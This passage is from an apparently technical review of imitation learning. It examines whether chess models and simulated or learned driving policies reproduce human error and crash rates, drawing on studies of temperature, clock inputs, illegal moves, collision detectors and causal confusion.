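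Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, tested this idea with simulated experts who wrote sentences about a fictional world. Each expert knew only a fraction of the facts and was wrong at random about the rest. After training on 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, a language model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. At temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts'. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often share misconceptions, which a vote does not remove.

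The improvement from lowering the temperature came mostly from a small share of positions. In 100 games by the network trained on players rated up to 1000, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the expected probability of winning by 2.15 percentage points per move on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions. They suggest that a weak player may play reasonably until a serious error at a critical moment, so a vote that removes such errors changes the result of the game even though most moves are about as good as before.

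The paper attributes the third network's failure to surpass its data to a lack of diversity in the players' moves. Players rated up to 1500 agree with one another more than weaker players do, at least in the positions common enough to compare, so a vote has fewer random errors to remove. This is plausible, but another possibility is that the networks reached a limit on their own ability. The two that did surpass their data both stopped near 1500, which may be about as well as a network of that size can play from a list of moves without being given the board position.

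### Imitating strong players

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report that the weakest Maia models seem to play better than the people they imitate, but the model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players.

The clearest measurements come from Allie, a model that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) present in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained it on 91 million Lichess games, then had several versions play 7,483 games against people, so each version's own moves shaped the positions it later faced. One version sampled its moves at temperature 1 and was set to imitate players at its opponent's rating. Against opponents rated 1100, it performed like a player rated 1134. Against opponents rated 2500, roughly grandmaster level, it performed like a player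 rated only 2136, who would be expected to score about 11% against them, compared with 50% for an equal player.

Random slips from sampling explain only part of this gap. Another version, which always played the most probable move for a 2500-rated player, performed at 2260 against 2500-rated opponents. That recovers about a third of the missing 364 points, so most of the shortfall comes from the moves the model rates most likely. A third version recovered all of it by exploring possible continuations before each move, 50 on average and more in positions where it predicted a human would think longer. It performed at 2528, although everything it used to choose and judge those continuations came from human games.

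Strong players calculate before they move, but game records contain only the moves they chose. A network that picks a move in a single pass can learn which moves strong players usually make, but it cannot check whether a usual move fails in the current position. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues write that without search, their models lose pieces in ways that strong players do not. Allie's opponents repeatedly complained of blunders late in the game, yet that was where the model matched human moves most accurately. The complaints are weak evidence, because the players knew they were facing a program.

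Move-matching accuracy barely reflects this difference in strength. When Jacob and colleagues added search to the Maia model of 1900-rated players, its accuracy rose from 53.2% to at most 54.3%. But in their chess and Go experiments, some versions with search both predicted human moves better and won more than 90% of games against the same model without it. In a hypothetical case where a strong player blundered on 1% of moves and the copy on 3%, the two would differ on only a few moves in a hundred, but the chance of getting through a 40-move game without a blunder would be 67% for the player and 30% for the copy.

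### A model that cannot see the clock

Time pressure is a major cause of human blunders, but most chess models trained on human games have no access to the clock. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured how this affects a model's mistakes. They trained two networks of almost the same size for a million steps each, on the same 1.8 billion positions. One received the game's time limits, the time left for each player and the time spent on the last eight moves. The other received zeros instead.

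Giving a model the clock seemed to make little difference on nearly 1.5 million positions from later games. The model with the clock matched 56.2% of human moves, and the model without it matched 55.5%. When players had less than 5% of their starting time left, a level Dziwniel and Lu call critical, the gap widened from 0.7 to 2.4 percentage points.

The effect on mistakes was larger. Dziwniel and Lu drew each model's moves at temperature 1 and had Stockfish score their losses in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn's value. Human moves lost an average of 60 centipawns with plenty of time and 136 in critical positions. In critical positions, the model with the clock came within 1.4 centipawns of the human average, while the model without the clock lost 14.9 centipawns less than humans did. When the human had plenty of time, the model without the clock lost slightly more than the human average.

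Blunders were then counted in 183,426 positions where a human really had been short of time. The figures are for the critical positions.

| Who chose the move | Share of moves that were blunders |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Model that receives the clock | 11.4% |
| Model without the clock | 9.5% |
| Model that receives a false, comfortable clock | 9.0% |

The last row uses the same network and boards as the second row and changes only the time inputs, so it isolates the effect of the clock. When those inputs indicate that the player has plenty of time, the model makes about a fifth fewer blunders. The rest remain, presumably because many positions that arise in time trouble are hard to play at any speed.

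An imitator that can't observe a cause of human error averages over it. The clock-blind model learned one blunder rate for each kind of position, between the rates of calm and rushed players. Its total number of blunders over many games could be almost right even though it blunders too often where people would be calm and too rarely where they would be rushed. The clock helps an observer predict when a person will blunder but not when the model will, so in this respect the model is less predictable than the people it learned from. Driving records also leave out many causes of human error, as the next section describes.

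Dziwniel and Lu also compared Maia-3 with a larger model that receives clock readings. In critical positions, the larger model matched human moves 4.9 percentage points more often, but 4.3 points of this advantage disappeared when they replaced its clock readings with readings from other positions chosen at random. The blunder counts are limited because they come from one training run per model and an open-loop test, in which the models chose single moves in recorded positions. Equal blunder rates also do not show that the model and humans blunder in the same positions.

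### Do imitators necessarily make too few blunders?

The result conflicts with a claim in *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026), which presents a chess imitator that accounts for the clock and the last 20 moves. Kumar reports that the model "systematically" underpredicts blunders. He thinks this is inherent in supervised learning on human games, because blunders are rare and so get little weight in training. He says all earlier models of human chess have the same limitation.

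The claim holds for a model's top prediction but not for its sampled moves. Kumar S evaluated Otter's highest-probability move. In the earlier example where 10% of players blunder, even a perfect model's top prediction is always the good move, so counting top predictions would suggest that the model gives blunders no probability. Sampled at temperature 1, the same model blunders as often as the players do.

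Otter minimizes log loss, which rewards matching how often humans play each move, including blunders. It is therefore not trained to predict only the most common move, as Kumar S suggests by writing that it learns "modal human behavior". Dziwniel and Lu's model had the same objective for its moves, and its sampled blunder rate was within 0.2 percentage points of the human rate. So the rarity of blunders does not by itself make an imitator underpredict them. A missing input can, as it did for the model that was not given clock times, and so can sampling at a low temperature.

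Part of the argument holds for events far rarer than blunders. As the previous section showed, log loss penalizes a wrong probability on a one-in-a-million event only slightly. Blunders make up a tenth of moves in time trouble, so an accurate rate for blunders in general is no evidence that the model has the right rate for any particular rare and disastrous kind.

A model can also reproduce a human blunder through a different process. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low player rating but finds the best move when given a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activations. The classifiers were about 96% accurate whichever rating Maia-2 was imitating. Retraining only the network's last layer, separately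 for each concept, raised the share of best moves at ratings below 1200 from 14.4% to 82.8%.

In these positions, the network contained the information needed for a good move, but that information had too little influence on its choice. A beginner who leaves a piece undefended has often just failed to notice the threat, although nobody can run the same test on beginners. The difference could matter if someone modifies the model, because a small change to one layer removed most of these human-like errors. This suggests that the errors depend on details of the network that have no counterpart in a person. Jiao and colleagues chose positions that Maia-2 solves when set to a higher rating, so the figures do not describe its ordinary play.

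### Illegal moves

Some chess models also attempt illegal moves, which competent players almost never do. Lichess does not accept illegal moves, so the training games contain none. Log loss penalizes a model only lightly for adding behavior absent from the training data, as the previous section explained.

Illegal moves arise mainly in models, such as Allie, that receive a game as a list of moves and must infer where the pieces are. Allie's most probable move was legal essentially every time in human games and 99.9% of the time in games of random legal moves. In random games, the figure fell to 96.6% when the king was in check, which leaves few legal replies. Allie gives illegal moves a combined probability of about 0.2%. This adds only about 0.002 nats per move to the training loss, but a model that sampled at these probabilities without filtering out illegal moves would attempt one in about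 8% of 40-move games.

Balogh and Jelasity (*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, 2026) deliberately searched for such failures. They trained 24 networks on lists of moves under various conditions and always used each network's most probable output. A network trained in the ordinary way on 500,000 high-quality games chose an illegal move 3.6% of the time in games it had not seen. When the training data was 16 million Lichess games, the rate was 0.15%, or about one move in 670.

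They then had the networks play against an opponent that makes only legal moves but can read the network's probabilities. Each turn, it picks the move that leads the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Each game began with ten moves from the training data. Against the network trained on 16 million Lichess games, this opponent induced an illegal move in just under 40% of games. The network did much worse when the games began with random legal moves instead.

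| Start of the game | Opponent that seeks illegal replies | Opponent that moves at random |
|---|---|---|
| Ten moves from the training games | just under 40% | 11% |
| 20 random legal moves | 67% | 24% |
| 60 random legal moves | 86% | 50% |

These rates overstate how often the network makes illegal moves, because Balogh and Jelasity also count it as a success for the opponent when the network wrongly declares the game over. Against a network trained on ten million random games, the opponent succeeded in 97% of games but got an illegal move in only 45%. Still, the trend in the table shows that how well the network follows the rules depends on how closely a game resembles human play, whereas a club player would still know how the pieces move in a random position, even if it looked strange.

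These failures are repeatable, unlike ordinary human slips. The network always takes its most probable output and this opponent follows a fixed rule, so the same opening leads to the same failure every time. Adding randomness by sampling from the network's four most probable outputs raised the opponent's success rate to 65%.

Developers can eliminate illegal moves by checking each move against the rules. Otter, for example, sets the probability of every illegal move to zero before choosing. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues let their networks try up to five times for a legal move before declaring the game lost, so some illegal attempts do not lower the networks' ratings. Filtering works because the rules of chess are complete and a program can check them instantly, but it would not prevent a legal move that no sensible player would make.

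### Blunders are common events

Most of the evidence from chess concerns frequent failures. A blunder rate of around 10% in time trouble is 100,000 times the one-in-a-million crash rate used as an example in the previous section. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg assembled 182 million human blunders to train a separate network that predicts them, whereas the 100-car study recorded 82 crashes in a year. With millions of blunders to learn from, a model that receives the relevant inputs can learn how often people fail and under what conditions, as Dziwniel and Lu found.

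Pure imitation does worst with strong players. Their results are closer to the case of rare failures, because grandmasters seldom make simple mistakes. But strong players also calculate further ahead than weak ones, and the success of search suggests that missing calculation is the main reason imitation does worse with them. Chess therefore doesn't show whether an imitator would match a failure rate of one in a million on a task that required no calculation.

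## Simulated traffic learned from human drivers

Developers test self-driving software in simulation before using it on real roads, and the simulator has to control the other cars. Some simulators replay recorded cars, which follow their original paths even if the tested car is in the way. Others use hand-written rules, which leave out much of what people do. Imitation learning offers simulated drivers that respond to the tested car and behave like people.

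These simulated drivers have to crash about as often as people do, so making fewer mistakes than people is a flaw in them, though it would be an improvement in a chess player or a driver for hire. If they are too careful, the tested car rarely meets anyone who fails to yield, and its estimated crash rate comes out too low. If they are too reckless, they hit the tested car in ways real drivers seldom would, and the estimate comes out too high. The accelerated testing described earlier can't fix either error.

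### One roundabout in Ann Arbor

In *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023) tried to meet this requirement with a simulator called NeuralNDE. It reproduces a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor that has the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. Roadside sensors recorded each vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second.

The training data covered seven hours of one day in May 2021 and about 17,000 road users (Feng, Yan and Liu, 2023, *Modeling Naturalistic Driving Environment with High-Resolution Trajectory Data*). The human crash rate, which came from other records, including police reports, was 1.21 crashes per 10,000 km, or about 195 per million miles. That is far above the rates given earlier for ordinary driving, presumably because cars in a roundabout are close to conflicting traffic almost the whole way.

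If each vehicle drove 150 meters through the roundabout, the seven hours of training data contain about 2,550 km of driving. Even at this rate, one would expect only 0.3 crashes over that distance, so the network most likely had no crash to learn from.

NeuralNDE has three main parts:

1. A *behavior network* receives the last two seconds of every vehicle's movement and predicts where each vehicle will go. For each position it gives a bell curve, from which the simulator draws at random. The training combines imitation with a second objective: another network learns to tell simulated trajectories from real ones, and the behavior network is adjusted until that becomes difficult.
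2. A *conflict critic* checks whether the drawn positions would make two vehicles overlap 0.4 seconds later. If so, it accepts the crash with a set probability, which depends on the type of crash.
3. A *safety mapping network* corrects the movements whenever the critic rejects a crash. It learned from a physical rule that pushes vehicles apart along the direction each is heading, applied to randomly generated situations. It contains no information about how people avoid crashes.

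Yan and colleagues ran the simulator for about 15,000 simulated hours. Its distributions of speed, distance between vehicles, and the gaps at which drivers yield were close to the real ones, and closer than those from SUMO, a widely used simulator with hand-written rules. Its crash rate was 1.25 per 10,000 km, about 3% above the real figure.

### Where the human crash rate came from

The match in crash rates provides almost no evidence about imitation, because Yan and colleagues tuned the critic's acceptance probability to produce it. They started with a guess, ran the simulator, multiplied the guess by the ratio of the real crash rate to the simulated one, and repeated this until the rates agreed. For example, if accepting 1% of predicted crashes gave 5 crashes per 10,000 km, compared with the real rate of 1.21, they would next accept 1% × 1.21 / 5, or about 0.24%.

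The mix of crash types came from a similar adjustment. If sideswipes made up 20% of simulated crashes and 40% of real ones, the critic would accept sideswipes twice as often. If the roundabout's real crash rate had been half as high, the same network trained on the same seven hours could have matched it too, with a lower acceptance probability.

Imitation alone did much worse. Yan and colleagues write that the behavior network predicts dangerous situations inaccurately and produces unrealistically high crash rates because nearly all its training data show normal driving. When they tested the parts separately, they found that the safety mapping network reduced the crash rate by several orders of magnitude. A crash rate 100 times the final one would mean a crash every 80 km, and 1,000 times would mean one every 8 km.

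The bell curves help explain how a network can drive normally and still crash this often. In an invented example, two cars drive side by side with a meter between them, and the network predicts each car's sideways position with a standard deviation of 25 cm. If the simulator draws the two positions independently, the cars overlap about once in 430 draws, which at 2.5 draws a second is about once every three minutes. With a standard deviation of 10 cm, the chance per draw falls below one in a trillion. An error of 15 cm in the spread would hardly alter the distribution of speeds or distances, but it can determine whether the cars collide every few minutes or almost never. The training loss falls little when such collisions are removed, for the reasons given in the section on average matches.

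Some results are better evidence that the simulator resembles people. Yan and colleagues tuned the rate and type of crashes but not their severity, which was also close to the real distribution. The distribution of near misses, measured by how soon one vehicle enters a spot that another has just left, was close too. But the near misses depend partly on the safety mapping network, which intervenes just before a crash. The crash comparison also covers only one roundabout. For a second one, in Germany, Yan and colleagues checked only ordinary driving.

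### Adding human error by hand

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, approaches human crashes more directly. Its simulated drivers follow standard formulas for keeping a distance from the car ahead and for changing lanes, with some settings fitted to recorded driving. They are not trained by imitation.

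Simulated drivers that follow these formulas don't crash, because the formulas describe crash-free traffic. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each simulated driver a probability of temporarily failing to notice other vehicles, traffic lights or signs. A driver who misses a red light drives normally, as if the light were not there. After calibration against five years of Michigan crash records, the simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality.

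Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the method in more detail in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. They cite research that attributes 41% of crashes to failures of recognition, 33% to bad decisions, 11% to poor execution and 7% to sleep. But their simulated drivers err by ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which mainly represents failures of recognition. To fit the mix of crash types, the calibration estimates how much each kind of error contributes to each type of crash, scales the error probabilities up or down, and reruns the simulation. Each round can at most double or halve a probability, because an error's effect on crashes is roughly proportional to its probability only for small changes.

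As in NeuralNDE, the crash rate is an input, but the crashes now start with a lapse of attention, as most crashes in the 100-car study did. A lapse lasting several moments resembles human error more than an unlucky draw from a bell curve does. It also gives the tested car a fairer chance to react, since an inattentive driver continues along a predictable path.

The method can't supply the connection between lapses and circumstances. A real driver may look away because the road seems empty. If the simulator mistimes lapses, it can produce the right number of crashes of each type but in the wrong situations. Recorded trajectories can't supply the timing either, because they contain little evidence of what causes lapses.

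### How often current simulators collide

Most recent simulators cover many streets instead of one roundabout. They learn from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains more than 480,000 nine-second scenes recorded by cars driving through traffic. In a typical test, the model receives the first second of a scene and then controls all the road users for the remaining eight.

SMART (2024) is trained by behavior cloning and works much like a language model. It predicts each road user's next half-second of movement from a vocabulary of 2,048 possible movements. CAT-K (2025) starts from such a model and trains it further on its own simulated driving, using the runs that stay close to the recorded outcome. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports collision rates of 5.5% for SMART and 4.7% for CAT-K on the standard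 Waymo benchmark.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without a human figure from the same detector. Wang and colleagues provide one only in a second test, which excludes stationary road users. That test includes R1Sim, a model that receives reinforcement learning after imitation, and CRAFT, the team's own correction method.

| Traffic | Moving road users that collide | Scenes with a collision | Scenes with a traffic-light violation |
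|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human traffic | 0.56% | 5.2% | 20.7% |
| SMART | 3.13% | 15.1% | 38.8% |
| CAT-K | 3.41% | 15.7% | 36.5% |
| R1Sim | 3.36% | 15.5% | 36.6% |
| SMART with CRAFT | 2.60% | 11.9% | 25.9% |
| CAT-K with CRAFT | 2.46% | 10.8% | 26.6% |

CAT-K's advantage over SMART disappears here, so the further training may not have made collisions rarer. Reinforcement learning also made little difference to collisions, although it reduced how often vehicles left the road.

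Almost all the collisions that the detector finds in human traffic (first row) must be false positives. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about a twentieth of a mile in eight seconds. At the Michigan rate of three crashes per million miles, roughly one car in six million would crash in that time, but the detector flags one in 180.

They arise because the detector never observes contact. A sensor estimates the position and size of each road user, software draws a rectangle around it, and the detector counts a collision whenever two rectangles overlap. In dense traffic, a box that is slightly too wide or out of place is enough. Wang and colleagues excluded stationary vehicles because their boxes are especially prone to this problem and sometimes overlap from the start. (The traffic-light column has a similar weakness, since it also counts cars that remain stopped at a green light, as people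 often do in a queue.)

False collisions probably affect the simulated traffic as well, because each run starts from the recorded positions and sizes. If they are equally common there, about 2.6 percentage points of SMART's 3.13% are additional collisions. This correction is rough, since the boxes jitter in recordings and may not in simulation. But it hardly matters, because even if only one in a hundred of those additional collisions were real, SMART's drivers would crash about 100 times as often as the drivers in the 100-car study, who had the highest of the ordinary human crash rates given earlier.

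SMART's ordinary driving is nevertheless very close to the recordings. On a measure of difference that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1, it scores 0.011 for speeds and 0.006 for distances to the nearest road user. CAT-K comes closest of all the models to the recorded distances, but it collides six times as often as recorded traffic when the same detector counts the collisions. A model can therefore match people well on average and still have a very different rate of serious failure.

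### Braking for obstacles that the sensors missed

Wang and colleagues blame part of the problem on what the recording car can't detect. Their explanation goes as follows:

1. A driver brakes because of an obstacle ahead. The obstacle is hidden behind another vehicle or out of range of the recording car's sensors.
2. The data therefore contain the braking but not its cause. To the model, the driver has braked on a clear road.
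3. Training treats this as an ordinary example, so the model learns to give braking some probability when the road is clear.
4. In the simulator, nothing is hidden. When the model draws the braking action on a clear road, there really is no obstacle, and the car slows down for no reason.

This happens even with perfect training. Suppose that in 1,000 recorded situations where the road appears clear, 20 drivers brake for something the sensors missed. The model learns to brake in 2% of such situations. It brakes as often as the drivers did, but at random, because it can't detect what they were reacting to. The chess model without a clock had the same difficulty with time pressure.

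The mistake can also reinforce itself. The model's input includes the car's recent movement, and in the recordings a driver who has started to brake for a hidden obstacle usually keeps braking. If a simulated car slows by chance, that slowing therefore makes the model more likely to stop the car.

Wang and colleagues give an example that fits this account. In one recording, a car slows down, probably for an obstruction that the sensors missed, and disappears from the data after about four seconds. In CAT-K's simulation, the car keeps slowing until it stops in the middle of the road with nothing ahead of it. The standard benchmark rates this run as more realistic than one in which the car drives on (0.61 against 0.51), because the benchmark measures similarity to the recording.

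Such stops seem to be common. Wang and colleagues ran CAT-K from 15,000 starting scenes, 32 times each, and used automatic rules to label the behavior of every road user at each step. The rules marked about 13% of steps in the training portion as abnormal. Of those steps, 38% were collisions and 27% were unexplained stops. To compare the model with human drivers, we would need to know how many stops the same rules would mark in the human recordings, where a driver who brakes for an undetected obstacle also appears to stop for no reason.

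### How much the correction achieved

CRAFT leaves the simulator's network unchanged and adds a second network, an evaluator, which learns from the labeled runs to score behavior from 0 (abnormal) to 1 (reasonable). During simulation, the original network generates 32 possible next movements for each road user. The evaluator scores the scene that each would lead to, and the software raises the probability of movements with high scores. With the settings Wang and colleagues used, the odds of choosing a movement that scores 1 over one that scores 0 rise by a factor of about 7.4.

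In the test that counts all moving road users, CRAFT reduced the share of CAT-K's scenes with a collision from 15.7% to 10.8%, the 31.2% reduction the paper reports. (The 33.2% reduction in traffic violations quoted beside it is for SMART.) If 5.2% of scenes contain only false collisions, CRAFT removed nearly half of CAT-K's excess over human traffic.

This is useful to anyone who runs a simulator, but it only weakly supports the diagnosis. The evaluator learned to recognize collisions, wrong-way driving and several other faults directly, so it would reduce them whatever their cause. A better test would be to train the same model twice, once on complete records of a place and once on records with some road users deleted, and compare how often each version brakes or crashes without reason.

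NeuralNDE comes close to providing half of that test. Its roadside sensors covered the whole roundabout, so few of the relevant vehicles should have been missing, yet without correction its behavior network still crashed far too often. Missing causes are therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Even with perfect records, a model can cause collisions through small errors in predicted positions or by gradually drifting into unfamiliar situations. Wang and colleagues found that CAT-K behaved abnormally more often as each run went on.

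Another of their experiments suggests that recorded driving contains little information about avoiding failure. When they gave CAT-K an evaluator trained only on human recordings, the share of scenes with a collision rose to 19.9%. An evaluator of the same design trained on the simulator's own runs lowered it to 15.0%, and the full training method lowered it to 10.8%. The evaluator needed examples of the model's mistakes, which differ from the mistakes in the human data and are far more numerous.

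CRAFT also slightly worsened the match to human driving on distance to the nearest road user. The difference rose from 0.005 to 0.007, probably because the evaluator favors wider gaps, as Wang and colleagues suggest. Nothing in the method keeps the collision rate from falling below the human rate. A stronger or better evaluator could push it that low, and the simulated drivers would then be too careful to serve as a test.

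### Drivers trained without human records

In *self-play*, simulated drivers learn without human demonstrations. They start with random behavior and practice among copies of themselves, using reinforcement learning that rewards progress toward a destination and penalizes crashes. Because they don't copy recordings, they can't learn to brake for obstacles that a recording left out. They also experience the consequences of their own errors throughout training, so the gap between recorded situations and the ones a model's own actions create doesn't arise in the same form.

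Self-play, unlike training on log loss, penalizes every crash, so it strongly discourages even rare ones. The crash rate then depends on the size of the penalty, the amount of practice and the situations in the simulator. It could be far below the human rate or above it, and it does not indicate how often people crash.

Drivers trained by self-play would not necessarily follow human customs either. Two copies of the same policy might settle on a way of merging that works between them but surprises a person, unless the designers add rewards for human-like driving. To use self-play drivers as realistic background traffic, an engineer would still have to set how often they miss a red light or fail to yield, based on human crash records.

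## Driving systems trained on human driving

Careful drivers rarely drift off the road, so records of their driving contain little about how to get back onto it. Around 1990, Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a modified Chevy van from about five minutes of a person's driving. The person stayed in the middle of the road, so Pomerleau's software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van seemed to be off-center or at an angle, and paired each with the steering that would bring it back. Almost three decades later, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, still needed artificial mistakes, although their network for the self-driving company Waymo learned from about 60 days of continuous driving. In 20 simulated tests that began with the car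 off-center on the way into a curve, the version trained only by imitation never recovered. Two versions recovered every time, after training that added artificially displaced paths and penalties for collisions and for leaving the road, and put less emphasis on imitation.

The plain imitation model drove worse than the final model but predicted recorded human driving more accurately. A developer who compared the two only on recorded driving would therefore have chosen the worse one.

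### Failure rates on easy and hard segments

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, measured how often policies cloned from human driving fail in situations of different difficulty. They split more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco into ten-second segments. A classifier ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's planners was to crash or nearly crash when driving them in simulation. A test run counted as a failure if the car touched another object or left the road.

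The table shows the failure rates of four policies, all trained on the hardest 10% of segments, which gave the best results overall. MGAIL is a form of imitation in which the policy drives in a simulator during training and learns to make its driving hard to distinguish from the recordings.

| Training method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | All segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% |
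| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% |
| Behavior cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% |

The last column comes from a separate set of recordings, which may be why its rates are not the lowest. Behavior cloning failed about twice as often on the hardest 1% of segments as on the hardest 50%. The standard deviation of the failure rate across difficulty levels was 1.29 for behavior cloning and 0.37 once Lu and colleagues added reinforcement learning. The reward only penalized the car for coming within about a meter of another object or the road's edge, and the car learned the rest of driving by imitation.

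On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than behavior cloning. But part of the improvement may come from driving less. The combined policy covered 88% of the distance that the human driver had covered, compared with 98% for behavior cloning, and a slower car has fewer chances to hit something in ten seconds. On the full set of segments, MGAIL failed slightly less often than the combined method, although the gap is about as large as the variation between training runs.

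The other cars in these tests replayed their recorded paths and could not react. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined policy and found that in 15 of them, a replayed car had hit the policy's car because the policy's car was no longer where the human driver had been. A real driver might have braked. The runs lasted ten seconds, so they also leave out errors that take longer to build up.

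Lu and colleagues give no failure rate for humans, which is the biggest gap in the comparison. At 20 miles per hour, a failure rate of 3.64% per ten seconds would mean one failure every mile and a half, whereas the drivers in the 100-car study crashed once every 24,000 miles. This 16,000-fold difference overstates how much more dangerous the clone is, because many simulated collisions would not happen on a road.

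Zhou, Shi and Li (2025), in *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, show how large this problem can be. They replayed recorded human drives in a simulator. When the surrounding cars also followed their recordings, the human's car collided in 0.1% of scenes. When a simple car-following rule controlled the surrounding cars, the human's car collided in 17.6% of scenes, because a recording can't respond to traffic that now moves differently. With the same rule controlling the surrounding cars, an imitation policy collided in about 12% of scenes, but this lower rate doesn't show that the policy was safer than people.

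### Right action, wrong reason

ALVINN, an early driving network, failed in a way that more demonstrations of the same kind would not have fixed. Pomerleau trained it on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on the right. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back it swerved from one side of the road to the other. It had learned to steer mainly by the position of the ditch, which was now on the left.

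In the recordings, a policy could match the driver's steering by following either the ditch or the road. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) studies this kind of mistake, in which a policy relies on something that accompanies the demonstrator's action but does not cause it. The paper's main example is a camera that films both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recorded data, this light indicates braking more reliably than a pedestrian ahead does, so a policy can achieve a very low training loss by braking when the light is on. But when the policy drives, the light comes on only after the policy brakes, so it cannot prompt the policy to start braking.

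The car's past motion can reveal the same information without any dashboard light. Suppose a system decides ten times a second whether to brake, and a driver brakes for three seconds once a minute. The driver's choice then changes only twice in 600 decisions. A policy that repeats the driver's last choice matches 99.7% of the record, but once it drives by itself it never begins to brake.

De Haan and colleagues tested this in several simple control tasks and Atari games by giving some policies the demonstrator's previous action as an extra input. In Pong, the policy with this input predicted held-out demonstrations better but played worse. For driving, they cite an earlier experiment in which other researchers trained two networks of the same design to drive in a video game and gave only one of them the car's past positions.

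| | With past positions | Without past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out records | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The network that looked better on recorded driving drove worse, as measured by distance, number of interventions and collisions. The collision counts varied so much between runs that they prove little by themselves, but the other two measures support the same conclusion.

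A policy with this fault can fail very consistently. Bansal and colleagues warn that a network may learn to stop at a stop sign only if the car is already slowing down, and such a network will never stop at one when it controls the car. A person who misses a stop sign today will probably notice the same sign tomorrow. To address the network's problem, Bansal and colleagues hid the car's past motion in half of the training examples, so that the network had to predict the driver's actions from other information.

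De Haan and colleagues proposed a more general remedy. They train one network that can work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which subset to trust by either letting the policy act and measuring its reward, or asking the demonstrator what to do where the subsets lead to different actions. Both options need information that recordings do not contain. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method that needs only the recordings. It addresses the case where the misleading input is the previous action, which the paper calls the copycat problem. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) discusses a related "inertia problem", in which a car driven by an imitation-trained model tends to stay stopped once it has stopped. Earlier researchers had traced this to the same kind of misleading correlation, since a stationary car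 in a recording is nearly always still stationary a moment later.

Zhou and colleagues tested for the copycat problem, in which a policy copies past motion, by keeping the first second of each recorded scene and changing the destination. Their imitation policy reached the original destination in 51% of scenes and the new one in 21%. However, the policy follows the route it rates most likely without considering the destination, which weakens the evidence for copying. When they instead used whichever of its six predicted routes ended nearest the new destination, it reached that destination in 31% of scenes. They do not report how often this version reaches the original destinations, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from copying past motion.

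Zhou and colleagues also added reinforcement learning, but it increased collisions, the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. With the original destinations, the share of scenes completed rose from 51% to 58%, but the share with a collision rose from 12% to 27%. Zhou and colleagues write that their method improves safety, which is inconsistent with these figures. The reward probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Zhou and colleagues gave a large bonus for reaching the destination, and their imitation policy had been getting stuck in a third of the scenes, where it was unlikely to cause a collision.

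### Familiar roads with something changed

Many researchers test driving policies in CARLA, a simulator that produces camera images and other sensor readings. The demonstrators in CARLA are usually programs, not people. A typical program follows hand-written rules and reads the exact position of everything around it.

In *Fail2Drive*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) built 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair run through the same place with the same traffic, but one contains something that the standard simulator does not, such as an animal crossing where a pedestrian normally would, or a road blocked by hay bales. Across seven learned policies, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower in relative terms on the changed routes, or 15 percentage points lower. TransFuser++, for instance, went from 78.5% to 61.1%.

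The loss depended heavily on what the change required the car to do. Gerstenecker and colleagues examined the four policies that did best on the ordinary routes, using a score that combines success with the simulator's own driving score. The combined score fell by only 7% when the car had to slow down or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by 34% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 54% when it had to do something rare in the training data, such as waiting at a completely blocked road.

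Several of these failures would be bizarre in a person. One policy, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact position of every object, so it cannot overlook anything. On a route with a construction site, its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score also fell to 0 at construction sites, but when they removed the sign instead. Each policy had apparently learned to change lanes in response to a particular familiar object, rather than whenever something blocked the lane. PlanT 2.0 also swerved around a mailbox that was not in its way, presumably because the mailbox's position resembled a cone's.

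In another test, a wall blocked the road. All four policies scored 0, though they scored close to 100 on the matching ordinary routes. Most of the walls carried a photograph of a road, which might deceive a human driver for a moment, but one in five was plain brick. TransFuser++ also has a laser scanner that measures distances, and a photograph doesn't affect its measurements.

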